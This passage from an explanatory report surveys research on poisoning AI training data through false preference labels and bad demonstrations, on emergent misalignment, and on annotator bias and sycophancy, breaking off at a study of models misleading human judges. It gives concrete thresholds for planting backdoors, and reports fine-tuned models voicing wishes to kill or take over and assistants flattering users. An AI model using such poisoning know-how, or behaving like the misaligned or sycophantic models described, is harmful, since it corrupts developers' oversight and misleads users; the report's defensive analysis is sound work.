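The swapped labels damaged helpfulness and instruction-following more than truthfulness and honesty. When the trigger was present, helpfulness scores fell by 21 to 58 points and instruction-following scores by 15 to 48. Truthfulness fell by 2 to 20 points, and honesty by less than 12 on every model. Without the trigger, scores stayed within a few points of an unpoisoned model's.

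Larger models were not reliably safer. In the scenarios with inserted names, the average success rate in the Qwen 2.5 family rose from 8% for the smallest model to 78% at 14 billion parameters, then fell to 54% at 32 billion. Both Yi 1.5 models stayed below 3%. These scores depend heavily on the choice of trigger. On Llama 3 8B, the success rate for one company name was about 6% with the benchmark's standard trigger, but ranged from 5% to 97% with others. A low score in the benchmark is therefore weak evidence that a model is safe. Related triggers that appeared in none of the poisoned items could also activate the backdoors.

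Fu and colleagues varied the poisoned share from 0.01% to 5% and found that the logarithm of the name's frequency rose in a straight line with it. For one small model, Phi-2, and one company, the fitted line is

log(frequency) = 93.94 × share − 7.22

Each extra percentage point of poisoned data multiplies the frequency of the name by about 2.6. Fu and colleagues conclude that even a little poisoned data can change a model dramatically, but their formula gives limited support to that conclusion. It predicts that the name will appear in 0.07% of answers with no poisoning, 0.12% when 0.5% of the data is poisoned, and 1.2% when 3% is poisoned. In this example, most of the effect comes from the last few percentage points.

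### Why some flips count for more than others

The formulas in the first section of this report help to explain how 212 labels can match 1,700. Take a pair of answers with a score gap z = r_A − r_B. A label for A pushes the gap up with weight 1 − σ(z), and a label for B pushes it down with weight σ(z). Flipping the label from A to B removes one push and adds the other, so the total change is

[1 − σ(z)] + σ(z) = 1

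whatever the gap is at that moment. In the earlier ten-vote example, the two weights were 0.1 and 0.9.

Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, build on this fact. ("Offline" means that the developer trains on a fixed set of comparisons collected in advance.) They study a simplified model that scores each answer by adding up weighted features, which are numerical properties of the text. If φ(A) and φ(B) are the lists of features for the two answers, flipping the label from A to B pushes the model's weights by

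v = β × [φ(B) − φ(A)]

The effect of flipping a label therefore has a fixed size and direction, which an attacker with access to the data could calculate in advance. The attack succeeds if the effects of all the flipped labels add up to the change the attacker wants.

How far K flips can move the model depends on how well their directions agree. Call the largest single push b, and let μ be a number from 0 to 1 for how closely the directions of any two flips can line up. The combined push can't exceed

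b × √(K + μK(K − 1))

| Similarity μ | Largest possible push from 100 flips, with b = 1 |
|---|---|
| 0 (all directions unrelated) | 10 |
| 0.1 | 33 |
| 1 (some or all directions identical) | 100 |

A push of 10 takes 100 unrelated flips but only 10 perfectly aligned ones. Random flips push mostly in scattered directions and partly cancel out, though they still weaken the training signal from the honest labels. Yang and colleagues also use the formula to guarantee that if an attack requires a change larger than the limit for K flips, no choice of K labels can produce it. Datasets with varied comparisons are therefore harder to attack than datasets full of near-duplicates.

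Kusaka and colleagues show that an attacker can use standard optimisation software to search for the smallest set of false labels that produces a given reward model. If the model's features are fixed, the labels affect it only through a set of totals, one for each feature. A model with 4,096 features and 100,000 comparisons has far more labels than totals, so many different sets of false labels produce exactly the same reward model.

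In practice, their method reduced the number of flips only modestly. Starting from RankPoison's 5%, it removed 8% to 30% of the flips on the two large datasets. On a third dataset with only 3,820 comparisons, it removed none because the models had more features than there were training examples. Some of the reductions also weakened the attack. On one model, using 30% fewer flips cut the growth in answer length from 55% to 27%. RankPoison already selects its flips carefully, so there was less room for improvement than in Pathmanathan and colleagues' comparison with random labels.

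The tests by Yang and colleagues were smaller still. In one, they planted an attack of 7 flips among 50 comparisons from a Stanford dataset, and both their search methods found all 7. This confirms that the methods can find an efficient attack where one exists, but not that a tiny share of flips is enough in a large dataset, because 7 out of 50 is 14%.

### More honest data, more false labels

Yang and colleagues also prove a minimum number of flips for their simplified model. Suppose the attacker has a target version of the model in mind. At that target, the honest labels pull the model back with some total force g, and the attacker needs at least

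|g| / (2β)

flips to cancel it. Because g adds up the pulls of all the honest labels, doubling the number of similar comparisons roughly doubles the flips required. (The β in the formula does not contradict the finding that a low β makes DPO more vulnerable, since the honest labels' pulls shrink with β too.)

A theoretical result by Nika and colleagues (2025) suggests the same about attackers who can only add data. As Yang and colleagues summarise it, the number of added comparisons needed to mislead offline RLHF grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. Adding comparisons is also less efficient than flipping them. In the earlier example with nine votes for A and one for B, an attacker can produce a tie by flipping four votes but would have to add eight.

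This is consistent with the 0.5% result, because 0.5% of a larger dataset is more labels. It gives requesters a reason to think in percentages. If the same share still worked, an attack that needed 212 labels among 42,500 comparisons would need about 5,000 among a million.

### From percentages to people

Suppose 200 annotators share 100,000 comparisons equally. Each supplies 500 labels, or 0.5% of the total.

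| Attack | Share | False labels | Annotators out of 200 | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor against DPO, influential comparisons (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 0.5% | 500 | 1 | Control of the prompts, the honest labels and a similar model |
| Backdoor against PPO, one subject (Rando and Tramèr) | 3% | 3,000 | 6 | Control of the prompts |
| Backdoor against PPO, the figure Pathmanathan and colleagues cite | 4% | 4,000 | 8 | Control of the prompts |
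| Backdoor against PPO, all subjects (Rando and Tramèr) | 5% | 5,000 | 10 | Control of the prompts |
| Longer answers from DPO (Kusaka and colleagues) | 5% | 5,000 | 10 | Sight of the labelled data |
| General harmfulness from DPO, no trigger (Pathmanathan and colleagues) | 25% | 25,000 | 50 | The honest labels and a similar model |

The estimated numbers of hostile annotators are based on the assumptions that each pair gets only one label, that hostile annotators falsify every label they give, that all their tasks suit the attack, and that the developer trains on every label. A further assumption is that the percentages hold for a dataset more than twice as large as the one most of these experiments used.

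The first row is the most misleading, because one annotator supplies 0.5% of the labels but the attack requires a particular 0.5%, the 500 most influential comparisons. If the platform assigns tasks at random, any one annotator will receive only two or three of these. An annotator who writes their own prompts might do better, but still would not see the other annotators' labels. Someone who can edit any stored record could falsify all 500. The 0.5% figure therefore describes a platform administrator, a vendor insider or an intruder much better than an annotator. The figures of 3% to 5% are a fairer guide to what colluding annotators would need.

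In a smaller team, fewer hostile annotators are needed. With 40 annotators instead of 200, each supplies 2.5% of the labels, so two people reach 5%. The relevant total may also be the safety data rather than the whole dataset. If only 20,000 of the 100,000 comparisons concern safety, and 40 of the 200 annotators handle them, two people could supply 1,000 labels, or 5% of the safety data. Rando and Tramèr measured their percentages on harmlessness data alone, so the share of safety data may be the better comparison, though the other 80,000 labels could dilute the effect.

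Collecting more votes on each pair makes the attack harder. Suppose three annotators judge each pair, the majority decides and the honest annotators all agree. Ten colluders among 200 annotators would control the majority on only 0.7% of pairs, and controlling 5% would take about 27 colluders. In practice, honest annotators often disagree, so a single colluder could decide some pairs.

Having one annotator write the prompt and another rank the answers, as Rando and Tramèr suggest, helps even more against backdoors. If ten colluders write 5,000 prompts with a trigger and the platform assigns the ranking at random, other colluders will rank fewer than 250 of them. Honest annotators will rank the rest correctly, which will train the model to ignore the trigger. This costs little because the number of labels stays the same.

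### Users who rate answers

When a developer trains on chatbot users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down votes, those users become unpaid annotators with roughly the access that Rando and Tramèr gave their attacker. They can also ask the chatbot for particular wording, which influences the answers available for voting. Rando and Tramèr warn that automatically using feedback from millions of untrusted users could make preference data even harder to keep clean.

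Hilel and colleagues reported in *LLM Hypnosis* (2025) that a single user limited to writing prompts and voting on the answers could change what a model told other people after it was trained on those votes. The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer trains its models, but the attack works only if the developer trains on the hostile votes without filtering them out.

The share of false votes is harder to estimate for users than for annotators. If a developer collects a million votes, an attacker would need 40,000 to reach 4%. That would take 400 accounts casting 100 votes each, which is a lot of activity to hide. An attacker would need far fewer accounts to target a little-known subject. If honest users cast 300 votes on answers about a small company, four accounts casting 100 votes each would outvote them.

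User votes can change a public model even when nobody is attacking it, as OpenAI found with the flattering version of GPT-4o. A thumbs-up also gives less information than a comparison. It may mean that the answer was correct, that it was pleasant to read or that it agreed with the user, and the developer has to decide how to turn it into training data. The safest choice is to use votes only to find problems for paid annotators to review, so that no vote enters training directly.

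### From small open models to commercial ones

All the experiments described in full used open models with at most 32 billion parameters, and most used about 7 billion. The effect of model size is too irregular to extrapolate to the much larger models that leading companies sell. Most of the experiments also measured harm automatically, for example by using GPT-4's ratings or a reward model's scores, which may not match what a person would consider dangerous.

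The researchers also controlled the whole training process. They knew the model, the algorithm and the number of passes through the data, and most trained on one preference dataset. A commercial developer mixes data from several vendors with labels from AI models, trains in several stages and may discard part of the data it buys. If AI models supplied half of the 100,000 labels in the earlier example, each of the 200 annotators would contribute only 0.25%, and corrupting 4% of the labels would take 16 people. Fu and colleagues also found that replacing DPO with a related method called IPO reduced the average damage on one model by about a quarter.

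No one audited the labels before the main training runs either. An annotator who prefers the harmful answer 500 times in a row would stand out in even a simple review of their work. To avoid this, hostile annotators would have to label many tasks honestly, so they would need a larger group to produce the same number of false labels.

Other differences favour the attacker. Many real saboteurs would want something narrower than a universal jailbreak, such as a more favourable answer about one product, and the experiments suggest that narrow aims need fewer labels. Developers of open models often publish their training methods and use public preference data, so an outsider can train a close copy and look for influential comparisons without stealing anything. The assumption that the attacker knows the data and the model is realistic for these developers, who should take the 0.5% figure more seriously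 than a company that keeps both secret.

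## How bad written answers spread through a model

An annotator who writes demonstrations can probably plant a backdoor with far fewer bad items than one who ranks answers. The ranking experiments in the previous section needed from about 200 carefully chosen false labels to more than 2,000. In one experiment with written answers, 50 to 90 bad ones were enough, which is fewer than a single annotator writes on many projects. Bad written answers can also do harm without any trigger. After researchers trained a model on bad car-maintenance advice, it recommended bank robbery to someone who needed money.

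None of these experiments used real annotators. The researchers generated the bad answers with a model, altered public datasets, or in a few cases collected faulty work that people had already published.

### What a writer can do that a ranker cannot

An annotator who writes answers can put a false claim straight into the training data, even if the model almost never makes that claim. Annotators who rank the model's answers rarely get a chance to prefer such a claim. A written answer of 300 tokens also gives the main model 300 separate targets to imitate, and the model trains on them directly, without a reward model.

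Bad written answers, like false labels, can affect a model's behaviour on subjects they don't cover. How far the effect spreads depends largely on what the answers have in common. The model can learn a hidden rule if they share a trigger, but its behaviour can change in general if they share only a tendency to give harmful advice.

### Poisoned instruction tuning

Instruction tuning means training a model on many different tasks, each written as an instruction with a suitable response. Wan, Wallace and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning*, showed that poisoned examples in a few of these tasks can affect the model's behaviour on others. They trained versions of T5, an open model, on ten datasets of about 500 examples each. The tasks were judging whether a text was positive or negative, or whether it was toxic. In five of the datasets, they planted negative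 texts that mentioned James Bond and labelled them as positive.

They then tested the model on 13 tasks that it had not trained on, using negative texts with the name inserted. After training on 100 poisoned examples, about 2% of this small training set, a version with 3 billion parameters labelled 92.8% of these texts positive. Its accuracy on ordinary texts did not fall.

The attack also worked with correct labels, so a reviewer who checked every example would have found nothing wrong with the labels. Wan and colleagues picked texts that were barely positive and repeated the name several times. Using 100 of these produced an error rate of 55.6%, and using 400 produced a rate of 77.6%.

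A second experiment tested whether poisoned examples could make the model fail at any task when the trigger appeared. The number of poisoned examples stayed at 756, but the number of tasks they were spread across varied. With two poisoned tasks, scores on unseen tasks fell by 10.6 points when the trigger was present, barely more than the 8.1 points for an unpoisoned model. With 36 tasks, they fell by at least 42.9 points. An annotator who works on many kinds of task could therefore do much more damage than one who writes the same number of bad answers for a single kind.

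### Does the attacker need a share or a number?

If an attack needs a fixed percentage of the data, a bigger dataset gives some protection. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested whether attacks do need a fixed percentage. The researchers came mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute. Their best-known result has little to do with annotation because it concerns pre-training, the first stage of training, which uses internet text.

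In the pre-training experiments, researchers trained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. They planted documents in the training data in which a trigger was followed by gibberish. With 250 such documents, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger, although the largest was trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. With 100 documents, the attack failed. In its summary, Anthropic restricts the finding to simple backdoors with low-stakes behaviours.

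The fine-tuning experiments are much closer to annotation. Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a smaller set of examples, in this case questions with written answers. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present and refuse them otherwise. They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service, once to do the same and once to switch from English to German after a trigger.

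In the German test, 50 to 90 poisoned examples gave a success rate above 80%, whether the dataset contained 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. GPT-3.5 needed more poisoned examples than Llama to learn to comply with harmful requests, but again the amount of clean data made little difference. For Llama, the researchers fitted this formula, where n is the size of the dataset and k the number of poisoned examples:

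success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Solving it for a success rate of 80% gives:

| Examples in the dataset | Poisoned examples needed | Share of the dataset |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 30 | 3% |
| 10,000 | 32 | 0.3% |
| 100,000 | 34 | 0.03% |

The researchers warn that other formulas could fit their results equally well, so the exact numbers matter less than how slowly they rise.

This appears to contradict the theory in the previous section, where an attacker needed more false labels when there were more honest ones. The difference is probably that the honest labels there worked against the attacker's aim. Here the additional clean examples were harmless questions without the trigger, which did almost nothing to make the model unlearn the backdoor. The dataset always contained equal numbers of honest refusals and poisoned answers, so the experiment doesn't show that 30 bad answers would be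 enough against the thousands of honest refusals that a developer's safety data might contain.

The learning rate, which controls how much each example changes the model, also made a difference. In the German test with 1,000 examples, raising it cut the number of poisoned examples needed for 80% success from 90 to 20. Poisoned examples worked best when they were spread evenly through the data. A developer who shuffles the demonstrations before training will spread an annotator's bad answers this way.

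If the InstructGPT contractors had shared the demonstrations equally, each would have written about 325, so one contractor could have written 90 poisoned answers and still done more than two thirds of the work honestly. A model learns to switch to German more easily than it learns a universal jailbreak, so this case is not exactly comparable to the six to ten colluding rankers in the previous section. Souly and colleagues mention infiltrated contractors as a possible route but say that researchers have studied its feasibility less than that of poisoning web pages.

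### Insecure code and hostile answers

In 2025 Betley and colleagues reported that a model trained on one narrow kind of bad answer began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects. They called this emergent misalignment. Unlike the attacks above, it doesn't need anyone to plant a trigger.

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes Betley's training data as 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code containing a security hole. Betley's team fine-tuned GPT-4o on these answers and then asked it questions unrelated to programming. According to *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026), its answers expressed a willingness to kill people and a desire to take over the world, neither of which appeared in the training data.

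Two comparisons helped to isolate the cause. A model trained on secure code did not become misaligned. When the training data kept the insecure code but had users request it for a security course, the broad misalignment largely disappeared, as *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) recounts. The faulty code alone was therefore not enough to cause the misalignment, and it also mattered whether the user expected working code.

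How often the model gives misaligned answers depends heavily on the questions. Schreiber and Goldstein report a rate of 20% on eight questions that Betley's team had chosen because the responses were interesting, and 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance.

### Wrong advice and the share of bad data

Wang and colleagues at OpenAI extended the experiment to eight other subjects, including health, law, personal finance and car maintenance. They had GPT-4o write 6,000 questions for each subject, along with correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They counted a response as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent to harm or control people, or promoted something illegal or unethical.

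Training GPT-4o on either obviously or subtly wrong answers made it broadly misaligned, while training it on correct answers did not. The subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect and are also harder for reviewers to spot. When a user asked for quick ways to make money, the model trained on wrong car advice suggested robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting.

People who write rubrics could cause similar harm without writing any answers. In another experiment, Wang and colleagues trained the reasoning model o3-mini with reinforcement learning, using a second model to reward inaccurate responses. This also produced broad misalignment, even though o3-mini received only scores and had no bad text to imitate.

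To see how much bad data it takes, they kept the dataset at 6,000 examples and varied the mixture of good and bad answers.

| Share of bad answers | Number out of 6,000 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 300 | No misaligned answers, but a warning sign inside the model |
| 25% | 1,500 | Mild misalignment from subtly wrong health advice |
| 75% | 4,500 | Mild misalignment from insecure code |

These are much larger quantities than a backdoor needs. If 40 annotators shared a set of health questions equally, ten of them would have to write only wrong advice to reach 25%. If four medical specialists shared the questions, one would be enough. Wang and colleagues caution that their figures are not a lower limit, since earlier poisoning attacks succeeded with much smaller shares.

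The percentages also refer to training on a single subject, whereas a developer normally mixes many. In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025), researchers added ordinary chat data to bad financial, medical or sports advice, which slightly reduced the misalignment in some cases but did not remove it. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports that the same amount of bad data caused more broad misalignment when it covered more subjects. Wan and colleagues had seen the same pattern with their 36 tasks. A requester can't assume that good data on other subjects will cancel out bad data on one.

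### How well the finding has held up

Schreiber and Goldstein reproduced the insecure-code result on GPT-4o, but the effect was much less reliable in open models. They trained 12 open models on secure code and, separately, on insecure code, then compared the two versions of each. Only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, which each have more than 200 billion parameters, became misaligned in both training runs. Three others became misaligned in one of the two runs.

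The change could be drastic where it occurred. The researchers asked DeepSeek-V3.1 to complete a sentence about what it would do if someone betrayed its trust. After training on secure code, the model wrote that it would end the friendship, but after training on insecure code, it described making the person beg for their life at gunpoint.

Training on insecure code seems to cause less misalignment than training on bad advice. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Chua and colleagues in which a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers about 42% of the time after training on medical data, but never after training on insecure code. The result of two models in 12 is therefore a poor guide to the risk from wrong medical demonstrations.

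*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) questions how stable the effect is, reporting that small details of the training data could change the outcome. Wang and colleagues had found that just over a hundred correct examples were enough to make a misaligned model behave well again. *An Emergent Mirage* describes a similarly quick recovery at first, but attributes much of it to differences in answer length. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) could partly predict a model's scores on particular questions from its internal activity before fine-tuning. The same bad demonstrations could therefore harm one developer's model more than another's.

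The rate of misalignment is also hard to measure. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites evidence that the rate changes considerably when a different judge model or cut-off is applied to the same answers, and that the usual score can confuse malice with a general loss of ability. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), raising the cut-off from 50 to 90 changed the rates, but the difference between models before and after training remained. The existence of the effect is therefore much better established than any particular percentage.

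### Why a narrow fault becomes general

The leading explanation is that a model learns many personas from the text it first trains on, including villains and people who give reckless advice. Strengthening one of these personas makes the wrong answers in the training data more probable, which reduces the loss. The persona's other habits then appear in answers on other subjects. This would also explain the security-course comparison, because insecure code is normal from a teacher who has been asked for an example.

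Wang and colleagues looked for such personas in GPT-4o with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a model's internal activity into features researchers can interpret. One feature, which they named the toxic persona, was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and weakening it in the misaligned versions made such answers less frequent.

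Later experiments with other models support this account. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traced similar features in four open models to stories about villains and domination in a sample of a million web documents. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* reports a more direct test, in which blocking a small set of persona-related directions in the model's activity during training reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.

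Because the researchers could both cause and prevent the behaviour, this is strong evidence for the models they tested, but it doesn't settle the question for all models. *An Emergent Mirage* reports only limited evidence of stable internal signs, and *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* treats the cause as unresolved.

### What a careless contractor would have to write

An appendix to Wang and colleagues' paper reports the closest test of ordinary human mistakes. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 vulnerable functions from public code and on about 5,000 poor answers to mathematical questions, all written by people. After they excluded models that had started producing garbled text, fewer than 1% of answers were misaligned, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. The excluded models sometimes gave answers that looked malicious, but so did models trained on good human work.

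This suggests, but doesn't prove, that ordinary mistakes are unlikely to turn a model malicious. The garbled text appeared after only 5 to 10 training steps, so the models that passed the check may not have trained on many of the mistakes. The code also came without the original requests, so GPT-4o had to write substitutes. Wang and colleagues do not rule out that human data could cause emergent misalignment, especially if the data is more clearly malicious.

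To match the successful experiments, a contractor's wrong answers would probably have to:

- make up a large part of the demonstrations on a subject, perhaps a quarter for health advice and three quarters for code;
- be harmful to a user who had asked for sincere help, with no warning and no sign that the user wanted a bad example;
- be fluent and close to the model's own style, as the answers generated by GPT-4o were.

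Tired or hurried annotators rarely work like this. They miss a special case in a program or give an outdated dose, but much of their other work is correct. An administrative mistake could come closer, for example if a vendor orders fluent but wrong answers for the rejected half of preference pairs and someone imports that file as demonstrations. Nearly every answer would then be wrong in the way the experiments required, although nobody intended harm.

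### Errors that the model simply copies

The more likely result of careless work is that the model repeats the mistakes. Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) tested this most directly in *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?* (this is not the Ouyang of the InstructGPT paper). They trained GPT-4o on sets of 6,000 examples in code, finance, health and law, with between 10% and 90% of the answers correct, then asked it 100 new questions in each subject.

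In finance, health and law, performance improved sharply as the share of correct data rose from 10% to 25%, and then levelled off. In code, it improved more gradually. Malicious answers became noticeable only when more than 75% of the data was wrong, and they never became noticeable in code. A model's performance in a subject can therefore fall well before its answers become malicious.

The paper is less helpful on small amounts of bad data. According to its conclusion, performance falls dramatically when 10% of the answers are wrong, but according to its results section, the effect of 10% to 25% wrong answers is insignificant. The comparison with perfect data is also unfair because the model plotted at 100% correct was GPT-4o without fine-tuning, so some of the difference could come from the fine-tuning itself. Two of the three researchers worked for Invisible Technologies, which sells AI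 training data and so has an interest in showing that data quality matters.

### Signs in the data and in the model

| | Hidden trigger | General shift in behaviour | Copied errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad answers needed in the experiments | Tens to hundreds | A quarter to three quarters of the data on one subject | No clear threshold |
| Signs in the data | A recurring phrase or pattern, often with answers that don't suit the prompt | Many harmful answers to sincere questions | Scattered mistakes that may need an expert to spot |
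| Answers in ordinary use | Normal | Sometimes malicious, even on unrelated subjects | Wrong on the affected subject |
| Signs inside the model | Hard to find without knowing the trigger | Stronger persona features | No known general sign |

Poisoned examples can stand out because the model predicts them poorly. Wan and colleagues trained a model on poisoned data for two passes and ranked the examples by loss. Removing the 6.3% with the highest loss eliminated half of the poison. After six passes, the model had learnt the poisoned examples too, and eliminating half of them would have meant removing 53.2% of the data.

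Loss is much less useful for finding a subtle mistake in a long answer. Suppose the model gives the correct dose a probability of 0.9 and the annotator's wrong dose a probability of 0.001. The wrong dose raises the loss on that token by ln(0.9/0.001), or about 6.8. Averaged over a 300-token answer, the increase is only about 0.02, which would be too small to distinguish from the normal differences between answers.

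Testing the finished model for a backdoor is difficult even if the tester has a rough idea of the trigger. Souly and colleagues trained one Llama model on 1,000 examples, 100 of which were poisoned. It complied with 96% of harmful requests when the trigger was present and with none when it was absent. With a similar but incorrect phrase, it still behaved normally 93% of the time.

A general shift is easier to detect because it can appear in answers to ordinary questions, if the test covers subjects outside the training data. It may also be visible earlier inside the model. In Wang and colleagues' mixtures, the toxic persona feature became more active when only 5% of the data was bad, before any misaligned answers appeared. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* reports that training on one subject leaves recognisable traces in a model's activity, though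 mixing in ordinary chat data weakens them. Both methods require access to the model's internals, which a vendor normally doesn't have.

A model can copy errors without showing either of these signs. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments, the models had on average learnt 93% of the insecure coding skill before they showed any misalignment. A developer who stopped training at that point would have a model that seemed well behaved in conversation but still wrote insecure code.

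## Telling bias, carelessness and honest disagreement apart

Carelessness, shared bias and honest disagreement look much the same in a file of labels, but they need different remedies. Asking more people the same question usually corrects careless errors, but it can make the result worse if many annotators share a bias. Sometimes annotators hold different views on a question with no single correct answer, and the developer may want to know that.

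### Why more votes cure carelessness but not bias

As the first section showed, random errors weaken a preference without reversing it, as long as fewer than half the votes flip. In general, if a share p of annotators prefers answer A and each vote has a chance ε of flipping, the share of votes for A that the requester sees is

observed share = (1 − 2ε)p + ε

If 80% prefer A and one vote in five flips, A gets 68% of the votes. A reviewer who knows the error rate can work back to the true figure. But the flips shrink A's lead over 50% from 30 points to 18, so establishing that lead with the same confidence takes nearly three times as many votes.

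Now suppose that 30% of annotators always choose the answer that flatters the user, and that 60% of the others prefer the correct one. The correct answer gets 0.7 × 0.6 = 42% of the votes and loses, although most of the unbiased annotators chose it. If the platform picks annotators at random, the chance that the better answer wins a majority changes like this:

| Votes on each pair | Random error (better answer gets 68%) | Shared bias (better answer gets 42%) |
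|---|---|---|
| 1 | 68% | 42% |
| 3 | 76% | 38% |
| 11 | 90% | 29% |

Biased annotators can most easily reverse the result on close questions. When 60% of the unbiased annotators prefer the correct answer, a biased group making up just over one in six of all annotators is enough to reverse the result. When 80% prefer it, the group would have to exceed 37%.

### High agreement, negative kappa

Vendors often report how frequently two annotators agree. This figure is misleading when one label is much more common than the other, because two people who both say "safe" nearly all the time will agree by accident. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

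κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance would produce.

Two annotators might each call 90 of 100 items safe and agree on 80 of the 100. By chance, they would both say "safe" on 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of items and both say "unsafe" on 0.1 × 0.1 = 1%, so the expected agreement is 82%. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about −0.11. These figures are possible only if each annotator marked ten different items as unsafe, which means they never agreed on the items that matter most for safety. If each had called half the items safe, the same 80% agreement would have given a kappa of 0.6.

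Annotators can have a high kappa and still be wrong. If two people always choose the flattering answer, and the platform shows the answers in random order, they agree every time and their kappa is 1. Their kappa would also be 1 if both copied the same chatbot's verdicts. A low kappa could come from carelessness, an unclear rule or a real difference of opinion.

### The appeal of being agreed with

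Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they believe or want to hear at the expense of the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, which came from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user questioned its answers with "Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake on 98% of questions.

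"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether annotators had encouraged models to agree with users, using 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, such as truthfulness and assertiveness, and a statistical model used these differences to predict the annotator's choice. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the best predictors, but its effect was modest, as no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6%. Annotators also favoured truthful answers.

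Sharma and colleagues showed crowd-workers a persuasive answer that endorsed a user's misconception and a correction that explained the mistake. The workers, who could not look anything up, usually chose the correction, but less reliably when the misconception was harder to recognise. The reward model for Claude 2 gave the false answer a higher score on 45% of the hardest misconceptions. When the correction came without an explanation, the false answer scored higher 95% of the time.

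Later models are also swayed by users' opinions. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) cites 2025 work in which a user's stated opinion led models to agree with a wrong answer 63.7% of the time on average across seven model families.

### How a slight preference becomes a strong habit

A few percentage points of bias in the labels can become a much larger bias in the model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, studied prompts in which the user says something false. In their idealised account, a small amount of RLHF makes the model more sycophantic if answers that agree with the user have a higher average reward than answers that correct the user. Only labels on pairs with one answer of each kind can create that difference, so a reviewer should check those pairs.

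We can estimate the size of this effect with the formulas from the first section. In the example above, the flattering answer won 58% to 42%, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(58/42) ≈ 0.32. With a penalty of strength β, RLHF multiplies the odds of flattery by e^(0.32/β). If a model initially flattered users half the time and every flattering answer had this advantage, RLHF would raise that to 66% with β = 0.5 and 96% with β = 0.1.

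Averaging log odds gives one-sided votes more weight than narrow ones, so a few cases in which nearly every annotator rejects the false answer can outweigh many mild preferences for agreement. For example, if annotators prefer the agreeing answer by 55% to 45% on four pairs but prefer the correction by 95% to 5% on a fifth, the average log odds favour correction.

Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models by having them score, for each prompt, 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. The agreeing answers scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The researchers then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score. Choosing from more answers increased sycophancy on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher, and reduced it on the others.

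They also suspect, but did not test, that the bias is strongest when the person who writes a prompt also labels the answers, because that person may share the misconception in it. If they are right, an operation that already separates the two jobs to guard against backdoors would also reduce this bias.

### How much annotators really favour agreement

Agreeing with a user is often right. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier studies did not separate deserved agreement from flattery clearly enough. The researchers, at Meta, had a model grade the answers in three preference datasets and judge whether each user's claim was valid. In tests, the model's judgments matched people's about 92% of the time.

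| Dataset | Who compared the answers | Preferred answer more agreeable | Preferred answer less agreeable | Gap | Gap on invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | Crowd-workers playing the user | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | Members of the public on an open website | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | −2.3 |

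The two answers were equally agreeable in the remaining pairs, which were the largest group in every dataset. Much of the preference for agreement concerned valid claims, where agreement was appropriate. This weakens the idea that annotators in general teach models to flatter, but the last column shows that some groups reward flattery on particular subjects. Visitors to Chatbot Arena strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured disagreement.

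Bhattacharjee and colleagues attribute part of the difference to how each project collected its labels. Members of the public may choose the answer they personally like, while annotators on a project about values may think harder about what a good answer would be. The datasets also contain different prompts and answers, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference comes from the instructions.

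Clean labels would not remove sycophancy altogether. In the same study, placing a profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 percentage points on average across 14 models. Rubrics had a smaller effect. Training with a judge model whose rubric emphasised qualities such as empathy and supportiveness produced about 3 points more inappropriate agreement than training with a rubric that de-emphasised them. The researchers chose qualities likely to cause this, so an ordinary rubric might have a smaller effect.

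### Wrong answers that convince the annotator

Annotators can also reward a wrong answer because they can't tell it is wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained models to answer questions about long stories and to solve programming problems. They paid 35 freelancers and 10 students to judge the answers, giving them three minutes for each story question and ten for each program.

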